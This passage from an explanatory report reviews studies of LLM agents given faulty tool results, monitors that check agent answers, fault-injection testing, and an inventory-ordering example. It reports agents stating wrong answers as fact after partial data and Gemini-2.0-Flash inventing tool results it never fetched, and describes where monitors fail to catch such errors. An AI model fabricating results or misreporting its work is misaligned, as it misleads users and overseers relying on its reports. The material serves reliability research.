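|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 11.4 | 0.3 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| FEVER | Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| FEVER | Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2 | 42.5 | 3.1 |
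| Calculator | Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

In every row, a tool that kept returning wrong results was worse than one that returned nothing. More believable errors had a similar effect. When the tool returned paragraphs from pages on related topics, Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.5 on HotpotQA, still well below 22.3.

Some of the loss may have come from agents that never answered. Each agent had at most eight steps, and GPT-4o used 7.81 on average with the corrupted search, so it probably often ran out while still searching. A harness that prompted the agent to answer from memory after three useless searches might recover much of the loss.

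A tool that fails only sometimes can still be worth using. If it is corrupted throughout a share p of tasks, it does more harm than good once

p > (clean − no feedback) / (clean − corrupted)

On HotpotQA this gives 56 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and 21 per cent for GPT-4o, though the study does not include this calculation. GPT-4o needs a more reliable tool because it answers better than Qwen2.5-7B without one.

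Zhang and colleagues then added a check that ran each search twice and passed on the result only if the two results mostly agreed. In tests with Qwen2.5-7B, no corrupted results got through. With 70 per cent of results corrupted, the check raised Qwen2.5-7B's HotpotQA score by 5.9 points but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by 4.8. Zhang and colleagues conclude that rejecting bad evidence helps only if the fallback is sound. On the 60 questions that Qwen2.5-7B could answer without feedback, the check raised its success rate by 50 points. On the other 240, it lowered the rate by 5.4 points, a drop that could be due to chance.

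The check's false rejections probably also limited the gain. If errors are independent, 70 per cent corruption leaves both searches correct in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 per cent of cases, close to the 8 per cent of results that the check accepted. A single search would have been right 30 per cent of the time, so the check discarded nearly three-quarters of the good evidence. Zhang and colleagues do not give this calculation.

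The models in this study are old, and newer ones probably have more knowledge and stop using a useless tool sooner. Their scores would differ, but the comparison with no feedback would still show whether a particular fallback is good enough.

Kaynar and colleagues tested other fallbacks by giving agents 30 tasks with eight tools and introducing nine types of fault. They always left another route to the answer, such as a different file. Agents most often stated a wrong answer as fact when they received partial data, doing so in 38.3 per cent of runs. They did so in 15.3 per cent of runs when the system denied permission and 6.1 per cent when a database was locked.

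They then added a monitor. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents, watched each run and could give advice after an error appeared. Before the agent submitted its answer, code checked whether the numbers in it appeared in any tool output and recalculated totals. Claude then checked whether the agent had answered the right question. If a check failed, the monitor explained the problem and let the agent try once more.

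| | Correct | Wrong answer stated as fact | Reported failure | Wrong answer stated as fact after partial data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% | 38.3% |
| Monitor, final answer checked by code alone | 54.7% | 13.4% | 31.9% | 40.7% |
| Full monitor | 56.3% | 10.8% | 33.0% | 32.1% |

The monitor helped overall, though some of the gain may come from a stronger model's advice. It did little about partial data, which produce no error message, and it never intervened in 224 of the 324 runs with such data. The code could not help either, because if a tool returns only half the rows of a table, recalculating their sum gives the same wrong number. The harness needs to flag rows when they go missing.

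Gurram tested a cheaper monitor whose only fallback was to withhold the answer. It withheld an answer after two tool errors, or if the answer contained a number that no tool had returned. With GPT-4o-mini, it withheld 186 answers. Without the monitor, the same model got 100 of those tasks wrong. Withholding the same number of answers at random would have caught about 130 wrong ones.

### Test with brief faults as well as permanent ones

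Albee and colleagues found that Mars Polar Lander's engineers tested for a stuck touchdown sensor but not for a brief false signal. For an AI agent, the equivalent of a brief false signal is a tool that returns one wrong result and then correct ones.

Agents sometimes recover well from a single fault. When only the first search was misleading, Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1 on HotpotQA, close to the 44.8 it scored with no misleading searches. Gurram's test also altered only one call, but this turned 286 of 516 correct answers into wrong ones, and in 157 of those cases the agent never repeated the call with the right value. The results probably differ because a HotpotQA question takes several searches, so later evidence can correct the first, while a weather question often needs only one call. A brief fault does the most harm when nothing makes the agent take another reading, as on Mars Polar Lander.

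Kaynar and colleagues' set of faults did not include any that were both brief and silent, like the one that probably destroyed Mars Polar Lander. The three brief faults (timeouts, network errors and locked databases) all came with an error message, and the silent faults were permanent.

A fault test is also misleading if the fault never reaches the agent. In Gurram's study, Gemini-2.0-Flash ran no tool in 165 of its 175 runs with an altered call, and often invented a result instead. The fault could not mislead it in those runs, but an earlier analysis had counted them as evidence that it rejected 95 per cent of the faults. Results also depend on the scoring method. Across all seven models, comparison with the correct tool results showed a 22-point rise in errors, but a panel of three language models found a rise of only 2.5 points because it had task descriptions instead of correct answers.

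He and colleagues ask what such tests prove. In the main false-success test, agents adopted the error in 101 of 141 runs. In 17 of those they had already seen the unchanged booking, in 27 they saw it later, and in 57 they never saw it. Agents therefore ignored evidence they had in only 17 runs, and in the other 84 they did not check in time. An automatic second reading would address most of the 84 but might not help with the 17.

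Developers can also train agents on faults. In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models with failed, truncated, misleading and redundant tool returns, and with unclear user requests. On delivery tasks with similar disturbances, Qwen3-8B succeeded 21.5 per cent of the time, compared with 16.0 per cent after the same training without faults. It also scored one point higher on undisturbed tasks. But when every training run contained a disturbance, the model did worse on both kinds of task than when no run did. The best results came from disturbing at most half the runs and gradually making the faults harder. The benchmark combines tool faults with unclear requests, so the result does not show how much the model improved at handling wrong tool returns.

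### A stock count of −40, or of exactly 1,000

Suppose an agent manages a shop's stock and orders enough of a product to bring the available number up to 200. One morning it reads −40. A sign check flags this immediately if the figure means units on the shelf, but some stock systems report

available = on hand − reserved

If 60 units are on hand and 100 are reserved for customers, a reading of −40 available units is correct, and the agent should order 240 to bring available stock to 200. If a fault has reversed the sign, 40 units are available and the agent should order 160. Replacing −40 with zero would lead to an order of 200, which is wrong in both cases.

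The agent can use the combination rule to tell the two apart. It should read the on-hand and reserved figures and subtract the second from the first. If the result is −40, it can order 240 units. If not, it should treat all three figures as suspect and read them again. If they still disagree, it should order nothing and ask someone to count the stock on the shelf. The shop's owner has to approve this fallback in advance, because for some products running out is worse than ordering too many.

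Now suppose the agent counts warehouse stock from a list with one row per unit, and the interface returns at most 1,000 rows. The agent aims to keep 1,500 units of a product and counts exactly 1,000. This number is harder to catch than −40.

| Check | Reading of −40 | Reading of exactly 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Fails if stock cannot be negative | Passes |
| Second reading | Corrects a brief fault | Gives 1,000 again |
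| Combination | On hand minus reserved confirms or refutes it | Last full count minus later sales gives a different number |
| "Limit reached" flag | Does not apply | Shows that 1,000 is only a minimum |

If the warehouse holds 1,640 units, an agent that takes 1,000 as the exact count will order 500 more of an overstocked product. The agent should fetch the remaining rows or ask for the total. Even without a flag, the harness can treat any count equal to a known limit as a minimum. A count of exactly 1,000 is rare, and a false alarm leads to only one extra request. If the agent cannot get the total, it should report "at least 1,000" and leave the order to a person.

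As part of placing any order, the harness should first check again that the product is still below its target and that nobody else has ordered more. Afterwards it should read the order back. None of the studies tested this example, but a developer could by reversing the sign of a single reading and returning correct values from then on. An agent that had stored the −40 would still order 240 units an hour later.
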